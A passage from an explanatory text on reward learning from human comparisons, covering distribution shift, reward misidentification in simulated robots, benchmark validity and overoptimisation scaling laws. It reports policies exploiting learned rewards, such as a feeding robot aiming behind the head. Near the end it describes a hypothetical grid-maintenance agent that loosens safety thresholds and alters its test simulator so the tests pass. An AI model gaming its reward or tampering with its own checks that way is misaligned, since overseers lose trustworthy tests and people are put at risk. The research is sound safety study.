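An observer can learn more if the person keeps choosing by the Boltzmann rule, with a fixed β, while their estimates of each option improve. The observer can then recover every option's value by counting how often the person chooses it, and the error shrinks as choices accumulate. The person's occasional inferior choices supply this information, as evaluators' errors did in the example of the gamble. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the Boltzmann rule does not capture the limits of human reasoning, since following it perfectly would require exact estimates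 of every option's long-run value.

The theorems are about actions, but evaluators who compare a system's outputs may also be learning. Some of their early answers may reflect a standard they later correct. A developer who fits one reward to all the answers gives the early ones as much weight as the later ones.

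## Learned rewards that predict choices well and still train bad behaviour

A useful learned reward has to stay accurate on behaviour that no evaluator has compared. Developers usually check a reward model by its held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of fitting that it predicts correctly. Those comparisons come from the same source as the ones used for fitting, so they show the same kinds of behaviour. Training then makes the policy do more of whatever the learned reward scores highly, and the policy can end up behaving in ways that appear in none of the comparisons. Statisticians call such a change *distribution shift*.

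High held-out accuracy rules out overfitting, in which a reward model memorises its training comparisons and does badly on new ones of the same kind. But it gives little information about how accurately the model scores new kinds of behaviour. Training moves the policy towards high scores, and so towards any behaviour that the reward model overrates.

### Three simulated robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using comparisons that contained no errors. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward, then made runs of varying quality by replacing between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. A program compared every pair among 324 runs by their true reward, giving 52,326 comparisons for training a reward model. The model's input included everything the true reward depended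 on. They checked the model's accuracy on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs, then trained new policies on the learned reward.

In the first task, a jointed arm had to move its tip to a target. In the second, a robot arm had to bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in the third it had to scratch an itch on a person's arm.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
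|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, and the scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

The feeding failure is easiest to follow on a number line. Put the mouth at 0, with positions in front of the face positive and positions behind it negative. The true reward falls as the spoon moves away from the mouth in either direction. The learned reward instead favoured lowering the *signed* distance, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. In simplified form, with distances in centimetres:

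| Position of the spoon | True reward (minus the distance) | Learned reward (minus the signed distance) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (in front of the face) | −30 | −30 |
| 10 (in front of the face) | −10 | −10 |
| 0 (at the mouth) | 0 | 0 |
| −20 (behind the head) | −20 | +20 |

Most of the runs approached the mouth from the front, where the two rewards are identical, so comparisons made there can't distinguish them. If only 2% of pairs included a spoon behind the head, a reward model could get all of those pairs wrong and still be 98% accurate. But training on that reward would encourage a policy to move the spoon behind the head.

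The spinning arm had a different cause. In the comparisons, faster joints went with slightly higher reward, so the reward model gave joint speed a small positive weight. If the weight is 0.01 and speeds in the data stay below 5, speed adds at most 0.05 to the reward at each step, which is too little to change many predictions. But a policy that spins at a speed of 500 would get 5 per step from the same weight. The reward model had correctly learned that reaching the target was better than folding the arm, but the speed bonus outweighed that preference.

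### Ruling out a failure of the training algorithm

A policy can also do badly because the learning algorithm failed to find behaviour that the reward model would have scored highly. To check for this, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and the policy trained on the true reward. If the algorithm had been at fault, the second policy would have scored higher.

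| Task | Learned reward for the policy trained on it | Learned reward for the policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The bad policy scored higher than the good one on the learned reward every time, so the algorithm had successfully optimized that reward. The true reward gave the opposite ranking. In feeding, for example, the bad policy's true reward was −27 and the good policy's was 129.

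The check had a different result for the Half-Cheetah robot. With the full set of comparisons, the learned reward scored the good policy at 816 and the policy trained on that reward at only 191. The learned reward was roughly right, but the algorithm had failed to maximise it. Tien and colleagues attribute this result to the simplicity of the task, in which the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

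They also distinguish their result from *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the reward is correct throughout training but the policy learns to pursue something that was only correlated with the reward.

The study uses three tasks chosen because the failure occurs in them, so its results don't show how common the failure is. The reward models were also small networks, and the comparisons were all gathered in advance. More data helped in one task, feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. Success at scratching never exceeded about 1%.

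### Irrelevant inputs, noisy answers and hidden food

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy, and removing more of them improved it further. This didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needed. A developer also has to know which inputs are irrelevant before removing them.

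Errors in the comparisons made the policies much worse, while the reward models' held-out accuracy stayed high. With two of the four kinds of imperfect simulated evaluator, the reward models were at least as accurate as those trained on error-free comparisons. One reward model with 99.5% accuracy produced a worse policy than another with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from fewer comparisons. In one test where the evaluator mislabelled under 3% of pairs, adding more comparisons with the same error rate seemed to make the policy worse.

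The usual advice that random errors only require more data applies to behaviour the comparisons cover, but not necessarily to behaviour that arises during training. Tien and colleagues measured how far learned rewards for a feeding task were from the true reward, on a scale where 0 means equivalent. The reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect answers on the behaviour in the comparisons (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the behaviour that arose during training (0.164 against 0.130). In another test, a larger network also matched the true reward better on familiar behaviour and worse on new behaviour.

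Hiding relevant information did the most damage. In a feeding experiment where the learned reward had led to 97% success, the researchers removed the reward model's information about where the food was, and success fell to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the robot could feed someone without this information, but the reward model needed it to detect that someone had been fed.

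Scratching remained difficult even when the reward model had every relevant input, no irrelevant ones and perfect answers to learn from. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model didn't learn this combination from the separate measurements. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input for whether the robot had just scratched, but that meant specifying much of the reward themselves.

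### Comparisons from the wrong stage of training

The endless rallies in Pong, described earlier, happened when Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start. A program answered every comparison according to the game's score, so human error played no part. The clips came from a policy that had not yet learned to play. Such a policy loses points constantly and rarely scores, which may be why the reward model learned to penalise losing a point but not to reward winning one.

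Comparisons collected throughout one agent's successful training run may still not be enough to train another agent. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward models from their best runs on nine Atari games, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. None of the new agents did significantly better than agents whose reward models had kept learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and the learned reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. The new agents probably found loopholes that the first agents had not, so the original comparisons had not corrected them.

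### Benchmark scores and trained language models

Developers of language models often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, which is a shared set of comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such scores predict results. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts on topics such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing would score 25%.

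They first used 113 reward models for best-of-n sampling. An early version of the public model Tulu 3, trained only by imitation, generated 16 responses to each prompt. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. They then used 17 reward models to train the same version of Tulu 3 by reinforcement learning, and the relationship mostly disappeared. The table shows five of the 17. The last two columns are averages over different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other.

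| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best of 16 responses | Policy after training (54.1 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on a later version of Tulu 3 | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Built on the starting policy | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Built on the starting policy, with other training settings | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on the starting policy, fitted to deliberately reversed comparisons | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

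The reward model in the first row was the best of the 17 at selecting responses but almost useless for training. A very low benchmark score did predict a bad policy. However, nine sound reward models were built on versions of Tulu 3 and fitted to comparisons on suitable prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

Malik and colleagues found that the trained policy did worse when the reward model was built on a different model from the policy, or had learned from a different mix of prompts. Even a moderate difference between models mattered, since Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 were both built from the same pretrained model. Distribution shift could explain the pattern, because best-of-n only selects among responses the starting policy already gives, while reinforcement learning changes the responses. But the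 experiments don't establish why a shared origin helps. The reported scores also overstate what a developer without such tests might get, because each score is for the best policy saved at any point in training, and that developer might have kept a worse one.

*R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that reason in writing before they judge and that had similar scores on three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same small model, Qwen3-8B, the learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed on general questions, science, code and instruction-following. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), benchmark scores were a fair guide overall, but a higher-scoring reward model didn't always produce a better policy. How easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. With a reward model of 7 billion parameters, the policy wrote longer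 and longer responses, while with one of 72 billion, response length stayed much more stable.

Benchmarks for responses tailored to individual users seem to predict policy performance even less well. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how reward models ranked on three such benchmarks with how the policies trained on those models ranked. The rank correlation was 0.37 for the paper's own benchmark, and 0.03 and 0.14 for the other two.

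A more direct check is to have people compare responses from the trained policy and see whether the reward model predicts their choices. The story-judging model from *LitBench*, for example, predicted votes on Reddit stories well but was poor at predicting which AI-written stories readers would prefer. This check requires some training first, so it works best when it alternates with training.

### Collecting comparisons throughout training

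Evaluators can keep comparing the policy's behaviour as it changes. Once a loophole shows up regularly in the agent's play, they mark it down and the reward model learns to give it less reward. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when they had stopped updating the reward model. With continuing comparisons, the game score sometimes dropped while the learned reward rose, especially when the evaluators' answers contained errors, but the score later recovered.

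However, evaluators can't correct behaviour that they keep approving. In some of the Atari games, human evaluators tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be heading in a promising direction, but the resulting rewards left the agent stuck repeating fruitless movements.

Tien and colleagues also tried this remedy. In each of 50 rounds, they took 10 new runs from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old runs, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. The reward model's held-out accuracy stayed very high, but the policy still performed poorly. They call the test preliminary and don't explain why the result differs from the one in Atari. The Atari evaluators compared clips of under two seconds, which may have made it easier for the reward model to identify what was wrong, but nobody has tested that explanation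 on these tasks.

### Choosing better questions

A few well-chosen comparisons could replace many others. For example, one comparison between a spoon at the mouth and a spoon behind the head would contradict the bad feeding reward, while a thousand comparisons between spoon positions in front of the face would not.

That comparison is hard to find. Christiano and colleagues got mixed results from choosing pairs on which several reward models disagreed, and Ibarz and colleagues found that this was no better than choosing at random and slowed training. Disagreement can miss the most important gaps because models fitted to the same comparisons may all learn the same shortcut. For example, five models that all reward a lower signed distance will agree about the back of the head.

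*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) has a robot work out what its teacher neglected when demonstrating a task. Someone showing it how to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop and another person can't attend to everything at once, so they might keep the cup away from the laptop but pay little attention to its distance from the other person. The robot estimates which features the person demonstrated well, which they neglected and which don't matter. It keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones and assumes that the rest have almost no effect on the reward. Then it asks for the comparison expected to reduce its remaining uncertainty most, which will usually be about a neglected feature.

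In simulation, the reward learned with this method was 13.0% better than with standard question selection after five questions, and 11.3% better after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. In a study with 12 people, the researchers also tried telling participants which feature the robot was unsure about and asking them to focus on it. The better starting beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them worked better than using either alone. Participants found questions with explanations easier to answer.

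Explanations can narrow people's attention too far. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the learned reward later got worse. This happened because answers about that feature alone don't show how to trade it off against the others. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the feature over everything else.

These results give only indirect evidence about distribution shift. Merker and colleagues assumed a known list of features and, in the user study, gave the robot the correct list of neglected ones. They also measured success by the quality of the 20 movements that the learned reward ranked highest in a ready-made collection, so the robot could not produce a new movement like the spinning arm's.

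### Asking for reasons

A comparison records which option the evaluator chose, but not which difference between the options mattered. Suppose a robot has to pick up a box big enough for some toys, and in every comparison the big box is red and the small one is blue. The choices fit a preference for red boxes just as well as a preference for big ones. The evaluator can resolve this ambiguity by adding "because the box is larger".

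*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses the reasons people give for their choices. A language model turns each stated reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents behaviour. The method splits each clip's representation into a part along that direction and a part unrelated to it. It trains the reward model to explain the choice using the first part and, in one version, to give both clips the same score based on the second.

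They tested it on four simulated tasks in which a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training. It was red for picking and pulling, and blue for pushing and placing. The researchers then swapped the colours. These are the accuracies of reward models that judged from images:

| Task | One task, usual colours | One task, colours swapped | Four tasks together, colours swapped | Four tasks with reasons, colours swapped |
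|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 83% | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Pushing | 100% | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| Placing | 98% | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Pulling | 100% | 5% | 59% | 98% |

In the pulling task, a reward model with perfect held-out accuracy was wrong 95% of the time after the swap. Reasons helped much more than training on all four tasks together. Joint training still helped without reasons, because the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, which made colour a less reliable shortcut.

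When the reward model received measurements of the scene instead of images, colour misled it less and reasons helped less. In the pulling task, reasons lowered accuracy from 91% to 86%. Evaluators may not have to explain every answer, though. With reasons for a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy on the picking task after the swap was 78%, compared with 54% for a standard reward model. Adding more comparisons without reasons helped little.

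Policies trained on these rewards also succeeded more often. But a program supplied all the reasons in the main tests, and "the cube is larger" was always true and relevant. People may give a reason that sounds good instead of the one that decided their choice, and no reason will rule out a shortcut that the evaluator never thought about. The feeding robot's evaluators could have said "the spoon is closer to the mouth" every time, and a reward model might still have learned the signed distance.

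### Pessimism about unfamiliar behaviour

Another remedy is to estimate rewards pessimistically where there is little evidence. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses when this works. Ordinary fitting selects the one reward function that best fits the comparisons. The paper's pessimistic method also keeps every reward function that fits nearly as well, scores each policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives it, and chooses the policy with the highest score.

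Consider three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Evaluators compare A with B ten thousand times but compare C with B only once. C has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison under the choice formula with β = 1. If C wins, ordinary fitting will push its reward as high as the model allows, since every increase improves the fit. The policy will then choose C, the worst response. Ten thousand more comparisons between A and B won't correct this. The pessimistic method chooses A because a single comparison leaves C's reward almost unconstrained.

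Zhu and colleagues prove that ordinary fitting can fail like this. In one of their examples, with four possible actions, its expected loss compared with the best policy stays at 0.1 or more however many comparisons there are. The pessimistic method's loss shrinks towards zero. Their general guarantee has the form

loss ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) × coverage factor

where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features the reward depends on, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and C is a constant that depends on how large rewards can be.

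The method succeeds when the coverage factor is small, which requires comparisons that vary enough in the features that distinguish the best policy's behaviour from a typical response. If the comparisons never vary in one of those features, the factor can be arbitrarily large and the guarantee becomes worthless. The comparisons don't need to cover bad behaviour, because pessimism steers the policy away from it. The same guarantee holds with any other policy in place of the best one. The method will therefore do about as well as any policy that the comparisons cover well, but it can't discover excellent behaviour unlike anything the evaluators saw.

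The proof also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Pessimism protects only against mistakes that the reward model can represent as possible. In the feeding example, if the features include both the distance and the signed distance, either can explain comparisons made in front of the face. The method then scores positions behind the head by the lower of the two and stops the spoon at the mouth. If the only feature is the signed distance, the comparisons determine its weight precisely, and with little uncertainty left, the method sends the spoon behind the head.

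Developers can't search through every reward function that fits the preference data when they use a large neural network, so they need approximations. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy is one such approximation, because it keeps responses familiar.

Tien and colleagues tried a similar penalty on their robots. They trained a second network to distinguish the behaviour in the comparisons from the new policy's behaviour, and reduced the learned reward by the network's estimate of how much the two differed. They tried four penalty strengths, and none helped. The policy learned to exploit the second network as well, and its performance got even worse. Developers of language models can calculate the penalty directly from the probabilities that the two policies give to each response, so they don't need a second network that the policy could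 exploit.

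## How much optimisation a learned reward can bear

The same learned reward can improve a policy under light optimisation and ruin it under heavy optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues showed this in 2020 by training several policies, each with a different KL penalty, on an early version of their reward model for Reddit summaries. Human evaluators then compared each policy's summaries with those by the Reddit users who wrote the posts.

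Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, evaluators' ratings fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. One heavily optimised policy wrote long, poor summaries full of odd mannerisms, although they still gave the gist of the post.

The team's other tests show the kind of error that heavy optimisation can exploit. Ending a summary with "What should I do?" makes it worse when the post comes from a forum for embarrassing stories, but a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred summaries with that ending about 66% of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter model did so only 25% of the time, but it preferred a post's title printed twice to the title printed once in 42% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller model. A policy that stays close to human writing will seldom print a title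 twice, so this error does little harm until training makes such summaries common.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracing the whole curve with human evaluators would take a great many comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used a simulated evaluator instead, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, and they trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They treated the gold model's score as the true reward.

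Let d be the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where the starting policy scores 0. The number a sets how fast the score rises at first, and b sets how quickly errors in the learned reward undo the improvement. The table uses the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Responses drawn (n) | KL distance | d | Gold score |
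|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The score peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2 and falls back to its starting value at d = 4. Choosing the best of 16 responses already achieves 90% of the peak gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, so it is unlikely that the formula only fits the data used to choose it.

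For reinforcement learning, the formula was

gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

with different values of a and b. The score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, so the decline is more gradual than with best-of-n. The formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further in KL distance for the same improvement. KL distance is therefore a poor way to compare it with best-of-n, and a KL limit that suits one method may be wrong for the other. The methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the learned reward. Similarly, Stiennon and colleagues had found that people judged the two methods to be about equally good at the same average learned reward.

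Larger reward models could bear more optimisation, because b fell steadily as they grew. If b in the example fell from 0.25 to 0.125, the peak would be twice as high and come at a KL distance of 16. Best-of-n would need 24 million responses per prompt to reach that distance, so a developer using that reward model would run out of computing power before overoptimising.

More comparisons helped too, although Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve it at all.

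The size of the policy mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started from a higher score, but both scores peaked at almost the same KL distance. This comparison covered only two sizes.

The gold model is also much simpler than a human judge. It always labels the same pair the same way, and its labels are correct by definition. The experiment therefore measures only the damage from the gap between a learned reward and its labels. Labels that favour responses that merely look good would cause further damage.

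### How the limit grows with data

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a formula that includes the amount of data. In it, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL distance the policy may move or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller.

Their theory treats optimisation as picking the best item from a pile. Suppose the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of n random responses is then about σ × √(2 log n) above average, and choosing it uses a KL distance of roughly log n. This explains why the gain grows with the square root of KL distance. Data sets a second limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The policy has no information about the rest, so the most it can do is choose the best of those 2M.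 Together, the two limits give

gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where K is the allowed KL distance and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The researchers also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons, a policy can get within a constant factor of this bound. When K is the smaller quantity, more comparisons hardly help, and when the logarithm is smaller, further optimisation is useless or harmful. A developer should therefore raise the allowed KL distance in step with the logarithm of the data.

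Additional data raises the ceiling slowly, because the ceiling grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. A hundredfold increase, from 10,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons, multiplies log M by 1.5 and raises the ceiling by about 22%, ignoring constants. With the constants included, the increase is 37% if only 1% of responses are relevant to each prompt.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts from the public chatbot comparison site Arena. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on increasing amounts of this data. For each trained model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

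For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak score, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The gap between the first two is too small to choose between them. The choice matters because a ceiling proportional to log M would rise by 50% instead of 22% in the example. For the two larger reward models, √(log M) had a clearer advantage. When the researchers added random errors that changed a third of the labels, the fit fell to around 95–96%, and log M fit very slightly better for the smallest reward model.

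The results strongly support slow growth with data, and give weaker support to the exact formula. A million comparisons is beyond the range the researchers tested. They selected or reweighted responses from the starting policy instead of training a new one, and they name human preferences and actual policy training as the next things to test. Real evaluators who share a bias could lower the ceiling in a way that a simulated judge with random errors would not reveal.

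The formula describes how high the peak can be but doesn't explain why the true reward falls after it. In the proof, the learned reward is the best possible estimate from the data, so optimising it further does no harm on average. A trained network's estimate is less reliable, and its errors determine what happens to the true reward past the peak.

### Why the true reward falls instead of levelling off

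Some errors only waste effort. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus random noise that has nothing to do with the response's quality, and both follow bell curves. Among responses with a given learned reward, the average true reward is then a fixed share of that score, measured from the average response:

share = variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

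If the two variances are equal, the share is one half, so a response that scores 4 above average is truly 2 above average, and one that scores 6 above is truly 3 above. The learned reward overstates the improvement, but more optimisation always helps. Gao and colleagues point out that noise like this can't explain their results, because their gold scores fell.

Errors are more dangerous when they are occasionally enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes *light-tailed* errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with their size, from *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

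With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can achieve a very high learned reward without writing better responses, while staying very close to the starting policy. Suppose the chance that a response's error exceeds t is 1/t³. A policy that produces a response with an error above 1,000 one time in a hundred raises its average learned reward by at least 10, at a KL distance of only 0.15. A policy that produces an error above 100,000 one time in 10,000 also gains at least 10, at a distance of 0.002. If that chance were instead exp(−t), each of these policies would have a KL distance of about 10, so a tight KL limit would exclude them.

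Selecting for high scores also fails if the errors are heavy-tailed and unrelated to quality, because nearly all extreme scores then come from extreme errors. As the cutoff rises, the average true reward of the selected responses returns to that of the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided that the true reward has no upper bound.

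They scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts that the larger model would greatly overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that using it one time in a hundred would take a KL distance of about 13 and raise the average learned reward by less than 0.03. They searched only a tiny fraction of possible texts, but they found no sign that current reward models have the heavy-tailed problem. A developer can also rule this problem out by capping the learned reward, although this is a bad idea where the true reward contains extremes, as with profits from trading shares.

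Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell even though reward models seem to have light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors are related to quality. In their example, true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learned reward is exact for responses whose quality is below -1 or above 1. For the rest, it adds a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

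| Keep responses with a learned reward above | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.34 |

As optimisation increases, the true quality rises and then falls, although the errors are light-tailed and average to zero at every level of quality. Excellent responses are rare, and their learned reward is never too high. Middling responses are common, and their learned reward is sometimes far too high, so they make up most of the highest-scoring responses.

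In a real reward model, error and quality are often linked by a feature that helps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues give the example of length, which may correlate with quality throughout the training comparisons but not in the much longer answers that optimisation produces. They expect such failures to be the main cause of the fall in their experiments. The robot arm that spun its joints for a tiny speed bonus is an extreme case.

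### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model for training to exploit, but performance still rises and then falls. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested it and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summaries in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven optimisation strengths, and GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

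With all three methods, letting the policy move further from its starting point improved performance at first and then reduced it. At high optimisation strengths, the largest models usually performed best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and got worse almost immediately. Performance declined least with IPO, and the largest model trained with it declined little or not at all. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't remove the decline, so training also exploited features other than length.

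Preferred responses can become less likely during training because the loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two responses in each comparison. Training can reduce the loss by making both less likely, provided that the rejected one falls further. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may include some that nobody compared. Rafailov and colleagues observed preferred responses becoming less likely. Win rates first improved as this happened and then declined, so some of the shift seems necessary.

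The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a best-of-n curve fitted them about as well. The rise-and-fall shape therefore appears to be general, but the exact equation is less certain.

New comparisons during training don't always prevent the problem if an imperfect model supplies them. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used a version of direct preference optimisation to train policies to write stories, with an AI judge comparing new pairs of responses at every step. A larger judge, trained on Reddit votes, served as the gold standard and gave each policy a chess-style rating.

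In one run, the policy and its judge each had 4 billion parameters. The judge had been trained to judge stories and wrote out its reasoning before choosing. The policy's gold rating peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with the same kind of judge, but one not trained to judge stories, was rated 542. Using the trained judge produced the better policy only if the policy's training stopped at the right time.

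Policy size mattered more in the experiments by Raychev and colleagues than in those by Gao and colleagues. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best at the end of the recorded training. The policy with 4 billion peaked around step 320, and the one with 8 billion around step 130. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they don't have the data to confirm it. Policies trained with judges that answered without reasoning lost an average of 60 rating points between their peak and the end, compared with 130 for policies trained with reasoning judges. Yet the reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold standard on human-written stories.

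These ratings are weaker evidence of good writing than they seem. In one highly rated set, 94% of the stories began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't tell how many others open the same way. When a different AI judge compared the two kinds of policy, it showed no clear preference, choosing those trained without reasoning in 42 of 80 cases.

### Ways to limit the damage

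Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score at any given KL distance. The penalty only made training settle at a shorter distance, which a developer could reach with less compute by stopping sooner. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Optimising a good reward too cautiously also gives up possible improvement. When Raychev and colleagues raised the optimisation strength η from 10 to 500, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. The improvement wasn't perfectly steady, and they didn't test high enough values to find where it would reverse. Developers can't use the learned reward to find that point, so they need other evidence. The summarisation team, for example, found its peak by collecting new human comparisons of policies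 saved at different stages.

An *ensemble* is a practical form of pessimistic scoring. The developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons and combines their scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest. This catches an error that only one model has learned, but not one they all share. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers in which ensembles or other cautious scoring reduced overoptimisation. One of these, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), states its main finding in its title: reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists related remedies, including penalising uncertain scores and merging several models into one.

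Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses. If each round of retraining makes the reward model as reliable near the current policy as it first was near the starting policy, and the distances moved in each round add up, then splitting a total distance d into k rounds adds b × d × log k to the final gold score. With b = 0.25 and d = 10, two rounds add 1.7 points to a score of 4.2, and gaining another 1.7 takes four rounds in total, so each extra round helps less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in later work by Wolf and colleagues, where repeated retraining slowed overoptimisation but with shrinking gains.

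### Could any learned reward survive unlimited optimisation?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a system capable of finding the highest-scoring policy would cause disaster if given a fixed reward for outcomes, unless that reward contained an impractical amount of information about what people want.

The main example is an AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on regular safety tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would do little harm, because it couldn't get such changes accepted. The developer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but a very capable agent would have many others.

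The theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information that the learned reward must contain about the true one. This minimum is the product of two quantities. The first grows as good outcomes become rarer among those that an arbitrary goal would produce. The second depends on the agent's chance of being able to bring about each outcome, averaged over the situations it might face, and equals 1 divided by the highest of these averages. It is large because circumstances can make any one good outcome impossible, so the reward has to cover a huge number of alternatives.

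Suppose true rewards run from −1 to 1, the lowest acceptable average is 0.5, and pursuing an arbitrary goal achieves about 0.01. The first quantity is then 2.3 bits. If no outcome has more than a one in a billion chance of being achievable, the reward needs at least 2.3 billion bits. Each comparison answer provides at most one bit, so the developer would need billions of answers.

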